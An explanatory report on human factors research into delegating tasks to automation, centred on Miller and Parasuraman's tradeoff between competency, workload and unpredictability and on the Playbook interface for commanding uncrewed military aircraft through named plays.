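# Competency, workload and unpredictability tradeoffs in delegating to automation

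## What is being traded when a person delegates to automation?

Delegation to automation means giving a machine a task and some authority to decide how to do it. A pilot delegates by typing a destination into a flight computer, and a soldier delegates by sending a drone to photograph a bridge without steering it there. The person saves effort but gives up some control over the details. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, have long asked what people lose in this exchange. In the 2000s, Christopher Miller, of the Minneapolis firm Smart Information Flow Technologies, and Raja Parasuraman, a psychologist at George Mason University, worked out one answer with several colleagues and designed a type of interface based on it.

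### From operating a machine to instructing it

An operator in direct control moves the rudder, valve or joystick and watches the result. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, writing about undersea vehicles, described supervisory control, in which a human controls a physical process through an intermediary computer (summarized in Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013, *Human-Automation Interaction Research*). The human sets goals and limits, the computer turns them into movements of the machinery, and the human monitors the process and intervenes when something goes wrong.

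Direct control suits an operator who has one vehicle and both hands free. Miller's *Delegation Architectures* considers a harder case: uncrewed military vehicles on land, at sea or in the air, whose operator may be searching a building, keeping up radio contact or avoiding fire, and may have several vehicles to run at once. Miller argued that people have solved similar problems for millennia by delegating to other people. The supervisor keeps responsibility for the outcome, says as much or as little about the method as seems wise, and leaves the rest to the subordinate. This only works if the subordinate knows the job, the supervisor knows the subordinate's limits, and the two have a common language for talking about tasks. How much work the supervisor saves also depends on how much authority the subordinate gets with the task, since one who has to check back before every step saves the supervisor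 very little.

Taking work away from an operator creates other work. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which deals mainly with process plants and gives some examples from flight decks, points out that designers who try to eliminate the operator still leave that person the tasks they could not automate. The operator must also watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Laboratory studies of vigilance had found that even a motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Taking over requires manual skills, which fade without use, and a mental picture of the plant's current state, which takes time to form. Operators of manually controlled plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to acquire it. Bainbridge also cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which the system performed worse with computer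 help, because operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well. The paper is an argument supported by some findings and does not estimate the amount of new work, but it gives good reason to doubt that an operator's load shrinks by the amount the machine takes over.

### How much to hand over, and who sets the amount

A level of automation describes how much of a task the machine does and how much authority it has. Sheridan's scale, the best known, has ten levels. At level 1, the human does everything. At level 7, the machine acts on its own and must then report what it did to the human. At level 10, it acts without having to seek approval or report.

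Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, observed that this scale grades how much authority a machine has but does little to specify what that authority covers. Miller gives the example of an assistant who books travel. The assistant has more autonomy if "get me to Los Angeles on Monday" is enough instruction than if they must be told which website to use and whether to reserve a car. They also have more autonomy if they may spend $5,000 without asking than if they must refer every decision above $100. Miller therefore treats a level of automation as a combination of how broad a task the machine receives, what resources come with it, and how much authority the machine has over each.

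In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens had already divided the scale in another way, by separating four stages of work (gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and giving each stage its own level. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) gives the example of THAAD, a US Army system for intercepting ballistic missiles. A single number for the whole system would not show that THAAD's automation is fairly high in the first three stages and low in the last, where a human controls the execution of a specific action.

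The manufacturer, the user or the machine itself can set the level of automation. For example, when a road ahead closes, a car's satellite navigation could display a detour and wait for the driver to tap a button, or it could change the route unprompted. In a static design, the manufacturer permanently fixes which of these the device does. With adaptable automation, the driver chooses and can switch at any time, perhaps having the device wait for a tap in a strange city but change the route unprompted on the way home from work. With adaptive automation, the device makes the switch itself. It changes the route without waiting if signals from the steering and brakes suggest that the driver is busy, and goes back to waiting for a tap when the road is quiet again.

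Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo list several kinds of trigger that designers have used in adaptive systems: critical events, measurements of the operator's performance, physiological signals, predictions from a model of the operator, and mixtures of these. With a critical-event trigger, an aircraft's air defense system might activate every defensive measure on board as soon as a particular type of attack sequence begins. This kind of trigger is simple, and designers can tie it to current tactics, but it activates the defenses whether or not the pilot is coping.

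The static device gives the same help whether or not the driver needs it. With the adaptable device, the driver has to remember the setting and change it, possibly at a junction when both hands are busy. The adaptive device removes that task, but the driver can no longer be sure what will happen at the next closed road. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe this as a tradeoff between more workload when the user invokes the automation and more unpredictability when the system does. They credit the point to a 2007 article by Miller and Parasuraman.

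### Competency, workload and unpredictability

Competency, the first of the three quantities in the argument, is the range of situations in which the human and the machine together behave correctly. It differs from speed or average score, since a pair can get through routine cases faster without being able to handle any new ones. Competency is also a property of the pair, so a navigation device with live data on road closures adds nothing to it if the driver misreads the detour.

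An experiment by Rovira and colleagues, described by Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, shows how a machine's ability differs from that of the person and machine together. Participants looked at a simulated battlefield, picked out the most dangerous enemy unit and chose a friendly unit to engage it. They had help from a computer aid whose recommendations were correct either 80 or 60 percent of the time. Correct advice made their decisions more accurate, especially when the aid named a single best choice. When the advice was wrong, accuracy dropped sharply with every version of the aid that ranked or recommended options, but not with a version that only listed the possible pairings of units along with facts such as distances. The drop was larger with the aid that was right 80 percent of the time, which the article attributes to over-reliance, because people look for errors less when errors are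 rarer. A buyer who chose the more reliable aid from these percentages alone would learn little about how people perform with it when it is wrong.

Workload is the mental effort and time that the operator spends instructing, supervising and correcting the automation. Its timing matters as much as its total. In the late 1980s Earl Wiener called automation "clumsy" if it adds work when the operator is already busy. The standard example is an airliner's flight management computer. It may save effort over the whole flight, but if air traffic control changes the runway late, the crew have to reprogram it during the last minutes of the descent, when they have the least attention to spare.

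Experimenters usually measure workload by asking people to rate it, most often with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, participants rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how well the task went. These ratings are combined into a score, commonly from 0 to 100. In the original procedure, participants also compare every pair of these six factors and choose which mattered more, and their choices determine how the ratings are weighted. Many experimenters skip this step and take a plain average.

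Another method is to give the participant a secondary task, such as watching a gauge, and treat lapses on it as a sign that the main task has used up the available attention. Kaber and Riley used this method in 1999 to assess workload during a target acquisition task. A third method is to take physiological measurements. Hilburn and colleagues recorded pupil size and variations in heart rate in military air traffic controllers.

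A questionnaire at the end of a session tends to understate a bad two minutes in the middle. A secondary task can detect those two minutes, but it adds work of its own. More importantly, both measures reflect the load of the whole job, while workload here means only the part that comes from dealing with the automation. Suppose an operator's NASA-TLX score falls by ten points with a new interface. The interface may be quick to instruct, or the operator may be spending more time typing instructions but so much less time steering that the total load still falls. The score alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

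Unpredictability is the extent to which the operator cannot foresee what the automation will do, so it always depends on the observer. A navigation device that sends a car down a farm track may be applying fixed rules to traffic data. The engineer who wrote the routing software might have expected that route, but the driver, who knows neither the rules nor the data, could not. Bainbridge similarly pointed out that when a control-room computer applies fully specified rules faster than a person can, and to more variables, the operator cannot check in real time that it is following them correctly. The operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

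A system can therefore be entirely deterministic and still unpredictable to its user. Predictability is also separate from reliability. An unexpected route along the farm track may well be the quickest way home, and a device that fails in the same way every time is easy to predict. However, a surprised operator will often struggle to tell a clever solution from a fault.

Unpredictability has no standard questionnaire comparable to NASA-TLX. Researchers mostly assess it through situation awareness, the operator's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next. In one simulation that Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe, participants supervised an aerial and a ground vehicle and answered yes-or-no questions about the situation mid-mission. Researchers still use the measure, and *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026) examines situation awareness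 alongside workload and trust. But it measures unpredictability only indirectly, because an operator may know where every enemy unit is without knowing which way their own vehicle will turn.

### The play, and the claim about costs

Miller and colleagues modeled Playbook, their family of interfaces for delegating to automation, on team sports. A play is a named task template known to both the person who calls it and those who carry it out. Miller (2014), in *Trust and Delegation*, gives the example of the "Hail Mary" in American football, in which many players run as far down the field as they can and the quarterback throws a long pass to one of them. The name conveys a goal and a general method, but leaves open who runs where and when the quarterback throws. A captain who wants something more specific can add instructions, such as running patterns for four of the players, though the longer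 call takes more time and effort. Playbook similarly lets an operator call tasks for vehicles in more or less detail.

The thinking behind it drew partly on older military research. From the early 1980s, the US Air Force funded "associate" systems, cockpit computers that inferred what a pilot was trying to do and adjusted displays and automation to suit. Miller and Dorneich (2006), in *From Associate Systems to Augmented Cognition*, count more than 15 major programs in at least five countries and conservatively estimate their total cost at $240 million. Pilots were often wary of these systems and frequently unwilling to use them in realistic settings unless they could control or at least override them. The army's helicopter version eventually let pilots tell the computer, in effect, that no attack was planned and that it should stop helping with one. Miller and Dorneich, who present their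 lessons as personal opinion, repeat a point Miller made with Funk and other colleagues in 2005, that any reduction in workload inevitably involves some loss of control, which designers can only handle better or worse.

Miller, Parasuraman and colleagues argued in papers from 2005 and 2007, whose main application was uninhabited military vehicles, that when a human and a machine together gain competency, the human must accept more workload, more unpredictability, or both. In their view, an operator who delegates through plays still faces this tradeoff but can choose from moment to moment which of these to accept.

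They reached this position by reasoning about how supervisors and subordinates work, not from measurements. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), written by a National Academies committee that included Miller, cites the 2005 paper for the view that a mix of adaptable and adaptive automation may be best, with the mix depending on workload, competency and predictability. The committee judged that more research was needed on the relative benefits and drawbacks of letting the human or the automation change the level of automation.

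## Why should more competency cost workload or predictability?

Miller, Funk, Goldman, Meisner and Wu stated the tradeoff in a 2005 paper on adaptive versus adaptable interfaces. Parasuraman and Miller followed in May 2006 with a book chapter, *Delegation Interfaces for Human Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*. Later papers cite the version in Miller and Parasuraman's *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, published in *Human Factors* in 2007.

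While competency stays the same, an operator can reduce workload by letting the machine decide more, which makes it less predictable, or make it more predictable by giving more instructions, which adds workload. The claim is that when competency rises, the combined burden of workload and unpredictability on the operator also rises.

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe a narrower tradeoff, between adaptable and adaptive automation. It leaves out competency and covers only the decision of when to switch the automation on. The broader claim applies the same reasoning to every decision within the task, such as which vehicle goes, by what route and at what height. It is also more doubtful, because it predicts that workload or unpredictability will rise whenever the human and the machine learn to do something new.

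### From more situations to more decisions

A drone that photographs bridges in clear weather may not be competent on cloudy days, because its usual way of flying doesn't produce usable pictures under cloud and it would have to behave differently. To include cloudy days, someone has to notice the cloud and choose whether to fly beneath it, wait for it to pass or use radar instead of a camera. On this reasoning, each new kind of situation brings at least one new decision.

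During the mission, either the operator or the machine has to decide what the drone does when it meets cloud. If the operator decides, the time and attention this takes add to their workload. If the machine decides, the operator saves that effort but can no longer be sure what the drone will do. Miller similarly describes higher levels of automation as the system making decisions about lower-level goals that a supervisor would otherwise have to make.

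These are inferences from how delegation works, and they have exceptions. A drone with a stronger airframe can fly in higher winds without anyone making new decisions, so the argument applies only to competency that comes from more choice, not from better equipment. It also leaves out the designer, who may have decided years earlier what the drone does in cloud. But to the operator, a designer's rule is no different from a decision by the machine unless the operator knows the rule and can see the conditions that trigger it.

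Much automation adds no competency, because competency is the range of situations the human and machine can handle together. A driver with a paper map could already get around a closed road. A navigation device that finds the detour takes over the driver's decision, which reduces workload and increases unpredictability, but it doesn't widen that range. The best-known measurements concern this kind of tradeoff. According to *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues found that as automation took over more of a task, workload fell and routine performance improved, but situation awareness and performance after an automation failure got worse. This is good evidence that reducing workload has drawbacks, but it doesn't show that handling a wider range of situations does.

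### An example with ten decisions

An example invented for this report illustrates the argument with numbers. Suppose that photographing a bridge involves ten decisions with two options each: which of two drones to send, which of two airstrips to use, and whether to go now or at dusk, follow the river or the ridge, fly high or low, use an ordinary or an infrared camera, make one pass or two, send the pictures live or store them, return by the same route or a different one, and land at the main base or a forward strip. Together, these decisions allow 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, different plans.

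The operator fixes four of them (the drone, the time, the route and the camera) and leaves six to the machine, so there are 2<sup>6</sup>, or 64, possible plans. If the operator has no idea which option the machine will choose for any of the six, the uncertainty is 6 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

Most operators would know more than that. Suppose this one foresees each of the machine's choices with 90 percent accuracy, and that a wrong guess on one choice makes a wrong guess on another no more likely. The uncertainty left in each choice is then

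−0.9 log<sub>2</sub> 0.9 − 0.1 log<sub>2</sub> 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits,

or about 2.8 bits for all six. The chance of foreseeing the whole plan is 0.9<sup>6</sup>, or 53 percent. An operator who is right nine times out of ten about each detail will therefore still be surprised by something on almost every second mission.

Now suppose the army wants the same pictures on cloudy days and in busy airspace. This adds four more decisions: whether to fly beneath the cloud or wait, whether to switch to radar, whether to climb or turn to avoid other aircraft, and whether to continue after a long delay. The operator and the machine can divide these decisions in several ways.

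| Who makes the four new decisions | Fixed by the operator | Left to the machine | Possible plans | Remaining uncertainty | Chance of foreseeing the whole plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator | 8 | 6 | 64 | 2.8 bits | 53% |
| Two each | 6 | 8 | 256 | 3.8 bits | 43% |
| The machine | 4 | 10 | 1,024 | 4.7 bits | 35% |

If the operator makes all four added decisions, the machine is as predictable as before, but the operator has to give eight instructions instead of four. If the machine makes them, the operator still gives four instructions but foresees the whole plan only about a third of the time, down from 53 percent. No row of the table keeps both the original number of instructions and the original predictability.

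The example treats all decisions as equally hard to foresee, but real decisions vary. Suppose that the operator can predict seven nearly obvious decisions with 99 percent accuracy and the other seven with only 80 percent accuracy. Average accuracy is almost the same as before. Using the four instructions on hard decisions instead of obvious ones raises the chance of foreseeing the rest of the plan from 20 percent to 48 percent, with the same amount of instructing. Miller's *Delegation Architectures* offers a similar rule of thumb, that the supervisor should give more explicit instructions and more oversight where there is doubt about the subordinate's abilities.

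### A law, or a limit on one design?

The results in the table depend on the operator's accuracy staying at 90 percent. Had it risen to just under 94 percent, the operator could have left all ten decisions to the machine and still predicted the whole plan 53 percent of the time. The four new decisions would then have required no extra instructions and made the plan no harder to predict. So whether the tradeoff holds depends on whether anything can raise the operator's accuracy, or make instructions quicker to give, without making something else worse.

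Training is the most obvious candidate for loosening the tradeoff. An operator who has studied how the drone chooses between climbing and turning can predict the choice. Studying takes effort, but workload here covers only instructing, supervising and correcting the automation, so by that measure training does loosen the tradeoff. If study time also counts, training still moves effort to a better time, since an hour of study in a quiet week is much less of a burden than ten seconds of thought under fire. It may also reduce the total effort if one lesson serves for hundreds of missions.

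Operators can also make some decisions before the mission begins. Miller and Dorneich report that pilots using the associate systems, the cockpit computers that inferred their intentions, generally authorized particular behaviors while still on the ground. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo recommend software that would let soldiers operating uncrewed vehicles specify, before they set out, the conditions under which to use automation. Deciding in advance reduces the operator's workload at the busiest moments, but it requires them to anticipate the conditions and to remember hours later what they authorized.

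Shared conventions instead link many decisions together. In Miller's example in *Delegation Architectures*, a team of trained pilots told only the mission name "Airfield Denial" would have a very good general picture of the mission. They would know that it has phases of approach, attack and return, and that it may include suppressing air defenses before or during the attack. Freedy, Weltman and colleagues (2007), in *Adaptive Delegation Interfaces (ADI) for Improved Situation Awareness and Reduction of Workload*, likewise expect a field's doctrine, jargon and tactics to limit what people and machines need to communicate about.

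In the invented example, a convention might link the ten decisions left to the machine into five pairs, so that flying low always goes with making two passes, for instance. That would leave five independent choices instead of ten, and 32 possible plans instead of 1,024. With the same 90 percent accuracy for each choice, the operator would foresee the whole plan 59 percent of the time, which is better than before the four decisions were added. However, the drone can no longer fly low and make a single pass. If a situation ever requires that, the convention has traded competency for predictability. It avoids this tradeoff only if the paired choices never need separating, or if the operator can separate them in the rare cases when they do.

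Better interfaces can reduce either the workload or the unpredictability that comes with more competency. In one Playbook prototype that Miller describes, an operator could create a viable Airfield Denial plan involving several aircraft with as few as five selections. *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* proposes, as a hypothesis for future experiments, that pilots will predict a system's behavior better if the display separates what the system has inferred about them, what it recommends, what they have authorized and what it is carrying out. But displays take time to read, and an explanation that takes longer to read than the decision would have taken to make saves the operator no time. Freedy and colleagues saw a risk that their interface for supervising several military vehicles would overload the operator with information,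 so they added an on-screen assistant to direct attention to critical problems.

The tradeoff is therefore more convincing as a limit on a given design than as a general law, because better training, conventions and displays can all, in principle, let an operator and a machine handle more situations without adding workload or unpredictability during the mission. If the operator's knowledge, the vocabulary for instructions and the display stay the same, someone or something still has to make the additional decisions, and the table shows what happens to them. In this form, the claim is useful mainly as a warning to designers who add capabilities to a machine without changing anything around it.

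### Unpredictability as a source of work

Unpredictability can add to workload, because an operator who does not know what a machine will do has reason to monitor it, although Miller and Parasuraman present the two as alternatives. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) cites a 1996 demonstration by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy that an operator cannot simply forget a task once a machine has completely taken it over. It also warns that turning active controllers into passive monitors can be a problem, especially when society still holds them responsible for what the system does.

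An operator can still have to monitor machines that make their own decisions. In the scenario that Freedy and colleagues planned for testing their interface, one operator supervises two ground vehicles and a surveillance helicopter that are clearing a route for a convoy. The vehicles can maneuver, deal with bombs, and aim and fire by themselves, but the operator has to monitor all of these functions and take control if a decline in any of them would delay the mission or make it fail.

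A little algebra shows when the watching cancels the saving. Let *t* be the time an operator needs to make a decision and enter it, *q* the chance of correctly foreseeing what the machine would choose, and *s* the time it takes to sort out a surprise. Leaving the decision to the machine saves work only if

(1 − *q*) × *s* < *t*.

If each instruction takes five seconds and the machine is 90 percent accurate, delegation saves work as long as a surprise takes less than 50 seconds to handle. Suppose a surprise takes two minutes, because the operator has to find the drone on the map, work out why it turned and decide whether to call it back. Delegating the four new decisions from the example would then add an average of 48 seconds of work per mission, compared with 20 seconds if the operator made them personally, so delegation would increase both unpredictability and workload.

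If the operator also has to check each of the machine's choices, the checking time *c* is added to the left-hand side, and delegation saves work only if *c* + (1 − *q*) × *s* < *t*. If checking a choice takes as long as making it, delegation saves no work. This would explain Ephrath's finding, cited by Bainbridge, that computer help made performance worse.

Predicting what automation will do can itself take work. One way to predict whether the drone will climb or turn is to consider the other aircraft, the cloud and the terrain, and work out what the drone should do. An operator who does this has already made the decision, so delegating it saves no work. Predictability reduces workload only when predicting takes less effort than deciding, as when the operator can rely on a habit, a convention or long experience of the same machine.

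In 1994 Charles Billings and David Woods cautioned that users may be unable to predict truly adaptive systems. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo discuss this warning and add that automation intended to reduce workload may increase it, and that automation which starts unpredictably may further impair situation awareness. They also acknowledge that several simulation studies suggest otherwise, and leave open whether those results would hold in practice. Freedy and colleagues, including Parasuraman, go further and argue that if a system adapts without the user's approval or knowledge, the harm from unpredictability may outweigh the entire benefit of automation. Neither paper measures that harm. Some of it may also be delayed, since *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation* concludes from earlier research that relief from immediate demands can lead to later problems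 with awareness, reliance and recovery.

This is consistent with the original claim, which allows workload and unpredictability to rise together, but it suggests that an operator cannot always reduce one by accepting more of the other. Delegating more decisions to the machine reduces workload up to a point. Beyond that point, it increases both workload and unpredictability, so the operator has no reason to delegate more. That point depends on how often the machine surprises the operator and how long each surprise takes to resolve. Measuring both would help a designer more than a workload score, which combines the effort of instructing the machine with the effort of recovering from surprises.

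### Predictable results and unpredictable methods

An operator often cares much more about predicting the outcome than about predicting the machine's plan, which is what predictability has meant so far. A manager who tells an assistant "get me to Los Angeles on Monday" may not know or care which airline the assistant will book, but can still be confident of arriving on Monday.

Miller distinguishes delegating a goal from delegating a plan in *Delegation Architectures*. A subordinate given a goal must achieve it by any available means or report that it is impossible, while one given a plan must follow it whatever the outcome or report that it cannot. If the subordinate is competent, a supervisor who delegates a goal can predict the result but not how it will be achieved. Delegating a plan makes the method predictable, but the result is uncertain, since a drone can follow its route exactly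 and still return with pictures of cloud.

In the example, the operator who fixes four decisions leaves 64 possible plans. Suppose all 64 are equally likely and 63 produce a usable photograph. The operator then has 6 bits of uncertainty about the method but a 98 percent chance of getting the picture. If only the picture matters, the operator can leave the remaining decisions to the machine with little uncertainty about the result, and the tradeoff largely disappears.

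For the vehicles Miller had in mind, the picture is rarely all that matters. The route determines whether the drone crosses another unit's airspace or shows the enemy where its operators are. An operator who has to take control halfway through also needs to know where the drone is and what it was about to do. The picture comes only at the end, while an odd turn in the first minute gives the operator time to intervene. If only some of these details matter, the operator can specify those and leave the rest open.

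A more serious difficulty is that confidence in results usually rests on past results. The traveler trusts the assistant because earlier trips went well. A machine that has just gained the ability to fly in cloud has little or no record there. Results are therefore least predictable in the new situations that the broad claim is about, at least until the operator has seen the machine handle enough of them.

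Researchers can study the two kinds of predictability separately. Gajos, Everitt and colleagues (2008), in *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces*, found that increasing either the predictability or the accuracy of an adaptive interface made users more satisfied.

### What would count against the claim

A counterexample would be a new version of a system that handles everything the old version does, plus some situations that the old version and its operator together could not. Operators would spend no more time instructing, checking and correcting the new version, and would predict its behavior at least as well. To measure how well they predict it, an experimenter could pause the mission before each of the machine's choices, ask the operator what it will do next, and compare the answer with what it does. If the claim is that more competency must always increase workload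 or reduce predictability, one well-run case like this would refute it.

Workload and unpredictability have to be compared per mission. A mission that nobody attempts requires no instructions and contains no surprises, so a drone that flies on cloudy days will almost inevitably cause more total work than one that stays in its hangar. If the claim meant only this, it would be true but of little use to a designer. It is informative when it predicts that each mission will need more instructions or bring more surprises than before.

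The experimenter would also have to report familiar and new situations separately. A navigation device that gains data on road closures may behave exactly as it did before when all the roads are open. If surprises occurred only at closed roads, the average number of surprises would rise, even though drivers who never encountered a closure would notice no change. That would support the weaker claim that new competency adds workload or unpredictability only when people use it.

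Testing the claim as a limit on one design is harder. The experimenter would have to add decisions while keeping the operators' training, the available instructions and the display unchanged, and then find no increase in workload or unpredictability. Defenders of the claim could still reply that something had changed, perhaps because the operators had learned from practice or because the new decisions followed an old convention. If they can always find a hidden burden of this sort, the claim is no longer testable. Both sides would need to agree beforehand on which burdens count, and in particular whether hours of training do.

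Lower workload combined with better performance is not enough to refute the claim, although studies of automation often look for that result. *Teaming With Technology*, a review of research on adaptive automation, accepted studies that measured at least one of task performance, safety, workload, trust, and learning. The safety category included measures of situation awareness, but the operator's ability to foresee the automation had no category of its own. The combined results of such studies could therefore be favorable and still leave unpredictability, one of the three quantities in the tradeoff, unmeasured.

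The simulation that Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe, with one aerial and one ground vehicle, has the same limitation. Participants identified targets unaided, with an automatic recognizer that came on at a set point in the mission, or with an adaptive one that came on only if they had noticed fewer than half of the changes on a map. Both recognizers reduced workload and improved participants' awareness of changes and threats, and the adaptive one improved awareness more. But the recognizer took over a job that participants could already do, so it did not clearly extend the range of situations they could handle. The awareness questions were about enemy units, and the reported measures did not include whether participants could tell when the recognizer was about to switch on.

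## How does a play let the operator choose the amount of detail?

In the bridge example, the operator made four decisions and left six to the machine. Miller and colleagues designed Playbook so that an operator could use the same interface to make four decisions on one mission, nine on another and one on a third. The machine therefore has to be able to take an incomplete instruction and fill in the rest.

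*A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* (Miller, Funk and colleagues, 2002) gives the fullest account of how a play lets the operator choose the amount of detail. The work was for a program at DARPA, the US military's research agency, that aimed to let one person control five or more uncrewed combat aircraft. Each drone then flying over Afghanistan reportedly kept four or five controllers fully occupied. One person could not steer five aircraft by joystick, so the operator would have to give instructions instead, and these would often have to be short.

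### What the operator and the machine share

Playbook is built around a shared task model, a hierarchy of tasks and subtasks that the operator and the planning software both use. Miller and Parasuraman argued in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* that delegation requires such a model. Playbook's model lists what the aircraft can do, not what the operator does, because the operator uses it to give the aircraft orders.

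In the 2002 example, the top of the hierarchy is a single task, Perform Mission, which the aircraft can carry out as a combat air patrol, an air attack or a ground attack. Every ground attack includes ingress (flying in), the attack itself and egress (flying out). It may also include suppressing the enemy's air defenses with artillery support, a decoy or an auxiliary attack. The model also fixes some of the order of these tasks. Take-off comes first, and if the aircraft assemble into a group, they do so before flying to the objective.

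To turn this general model into an order for a particular mission, the operator can select from the alternatives it offers, such as the decoy, and fill in blanks in its tasks, such as the location of the objective. The machine decides whatever the operator leaves open. The more of the hierarchy the operator settles before handing over the order, the more detailed the order is.

An operator can't usefully specify every detail of a plan. Miller and colleagues give the example of a plan that sets the flaps to 3.17 degrees at 27.16 seconds past 13:42. The right flap setting becomes known only fractions of a second before the aircraft needs it, so choosing one in the briefing room would waste the commander's time. Each system therefore has a lowest level for human commands, which might be "move to position" in one application and "achieve this speed" in another, and software handles everything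 below that level.

The operator also has to give a minimum amount of detail. A commander can't tell pilots only to fly a mission, and planning software needs some starting information too. How much it needs depends on the software. If the route planner cannot work without waypoints, for example, the operator has to supply them. Designers may raise the minimum on purpose. Miller and colleagues often required a human to name the target even where the software might have been able to choose one.

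Rank can further narrow the range of detail an operator works with. A lieutenant colonel responsible for many aircraft might have to stay at the upper levels of the hierarchy, while a captain would probably want to review even the lowest levels of each plan.

### How the machine fills in the rest

The planner, which Miller and colleagues call the Mission Analysis Component, works down the hierarchy. It replaces each open task with subtasks that could accomplish it, and repeats this until it reaches actions that the next piece of software can carry out. It also tracks fuel, deadlines and available aircraft, so a choice in one part of the plan can rule out options in another. For instance, if the operator has already committed every spare aircraft, the planner can no longer use an auxiliary attack to suppress air defenses. When several complete plans remain, the planner can choose between them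 based on how much of these resources each plan uses.

The planner must satisfy everything the operator specified. If it cannot build such a plan, it reports why. It can also check a plan while the operator is still composing it and gray out options that have become impossible. This keeps the operator from refining an unworkable plan. It also gives the operator a reason to enter the most important details first, because the planner will then fit everything else around those details.

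Once the operator accepts a plan, an event handling component adjusts it from moment to moment during the flight and passes commands to the software that moves the control surfaces and sensors. Some changes are too large for such adjustments. Miller expected the planner in a system for live missions to keep checking whether head winds, equipment failures or enemy action had made the plan unworkable, and to report it if so. IMPACT, a later prototype control station, does some of this. It monitors each play in progress and alerts the operator if a vehicle won't arrive on time, according to *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface* (2022).

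This division of labor affects what the operator can foresee. The finished plan shows the route, the aircraft and the order of events, but not the adjustments that event handling will make on the way. Adding detail beforehand reduces uncertainty about the plan but does little to make those adjustments more predictable.

### Five kinds of instruction

In *Delegation Architectures*, Miller distinguishes five kinds of instruction, each with a matching duty for the subordinate. A goal specifies the result, and a plan specifies the method. A negative constraint is something to avoid, such as a valley the drone must not fly through. A stipulation is something the plan must include, such as a waypoint or a particular aircraft. The subordinate must comply with constraints and stipulations if it can, and report if it can't. A policy states how much the supervisor values different outcomes, and the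 subordinate tries to achieve as much of that value as possible.

An operator can combine these, but they differ in how much certainty they provide. Suppose a drone has twenty possible routes. If the operator stipulates one, they know which route the drone will take. If they forbid one, nineteen remain, and the route is hardly any easier to predict. But if the forbidden route was the only one that would have taken the drone over another unit's guns, the operator has ruled out the surprise that mattered with a single instruction. Negative constraints suit an operator who knows what must not happen and doesn't much care about the rest.

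Policies suit commanders who have to give instructions long before they know the circumstances. Miller's example is a battlefield communications network without enough capacity for every request. A commander might give requests for weather information a value of 0.2, but 0.8 if they come from a reconnaissance task and concern data from a particular satellite for a particular division. The software compares each request with the commander's rules, usually starting with the most specific, and applies the first one that matches. A controller then assigns capacity according to the values.

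Higher commanders can have policies of their own. In one of Miller's illustrations, a commander values a request at 0.9, near the top of the scale. The next commander up values it at 0.5 and has chosen to replace the lower commander's figure. The commander above that values it at 0.7 and has chosen to average this with the figure from below, so the request ends up at 0.6. This saves workload because no one has to make a decision when the request arrives. But the original commander would have to know both higher commanders' rules to foresee how the network will treat the request.

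No system offered all five kinds. The Playbook prototype for combat aircraft accepted plans and stipulations, and the communications system accepted policies. Miller thought adding negative constraints would require little more than an addition to the interface, while adding goals would require changes to the task model, which contained only actions and left their purposes implicit.

### Airfield Denial, from five selections down

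The prototype was a planning tool for use on the ground before a mission. The operator first chooses one of three plays: Interdiction, Airfield Denial or Suppress Enemy Air Defenses. For Airfield Denial, an attack meant to stop the enemy from using an airfield, the operator must then choose a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point, most easily by clicking on a map. After these five selections, counting the play itself, the operator can press "Finish Plan".

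At this level the operator has decided what kind of mission to fly and where. The planner decides which aircraft go, whether they attack the air defenses, how they approach and what route they take. Instructing the machine takes the least work possible in this prototype, and the operator should be least able to predict the plan. Predictability need not be very low, though, since a trained operator knows the mission's phases from the name alone.

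The operator may prefer to choose the aircraft as well, perhaps because another mission needs two of them later in the day. To do this, the operator looks through the available aircraft and moves the chosen ones into a separate area of the screen. The machine still decides everything about how they fly. Instructing it takes a few more clicks, but the operator knows which aircraft will be away from the base.

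Next, the operator can open a menu of optional subtasks and add the suppression of air defenses, either before or during the attack. The menu lists only options that are feasible given the earlier choices. This choice greatly affects the mission's length and danger, so it probably removes more uncertainty than most. The planner still has to work out how to suppress the defenses.

At a more detailed level, the operator can select the ingress, choose whether the aircraft fly in formation or dispersed, set altitude limits at take-off, and place waypoints. Each leg of the route requires more entries, but the operator then knows where the aircraft should be at each stage, and the planner decides only what happens between those points. If the operator also specifies the attack and the egress this way, down to the lowest level open to human commands, the machine does little more than handle the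 aircraft and make adjustments in flight. This minimizes unpredictability but requires the most work from the operator before the mission.

The planner fills in whatever the operator leaves out to suit the available resources, rather than following a standard procedure. Miller and colleagues stress that the ingress template outlines all the acceptable ways of flying in, not a default one. The same five selections could therefore produce a formation approach on Monday and a dispersed one on Tuesday, when fewer aircraft are available. Fixed defaults would make the system easier to predict but worse at adapting to circumstances, so the tradeoff between competency and predictability also arises within a single play.

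Miller and colleagues expected that operators would often stop well before the lowest level, because they might trust the planner, have no time, or not need anything elaborate for the mission. Lack of time interested the researchers most, because someone running several aircraft at once is normally short of it. They also imagined pilots calling plays in flight, such as telling an uncrewed wingman to "Reconnoiter" an area. The pilot can give this order in a moment, but the wingman may then take any path at any speed. In the researchers' terms, the pilot gives up sensitivity in what they can command in exchange for speed of delegation.

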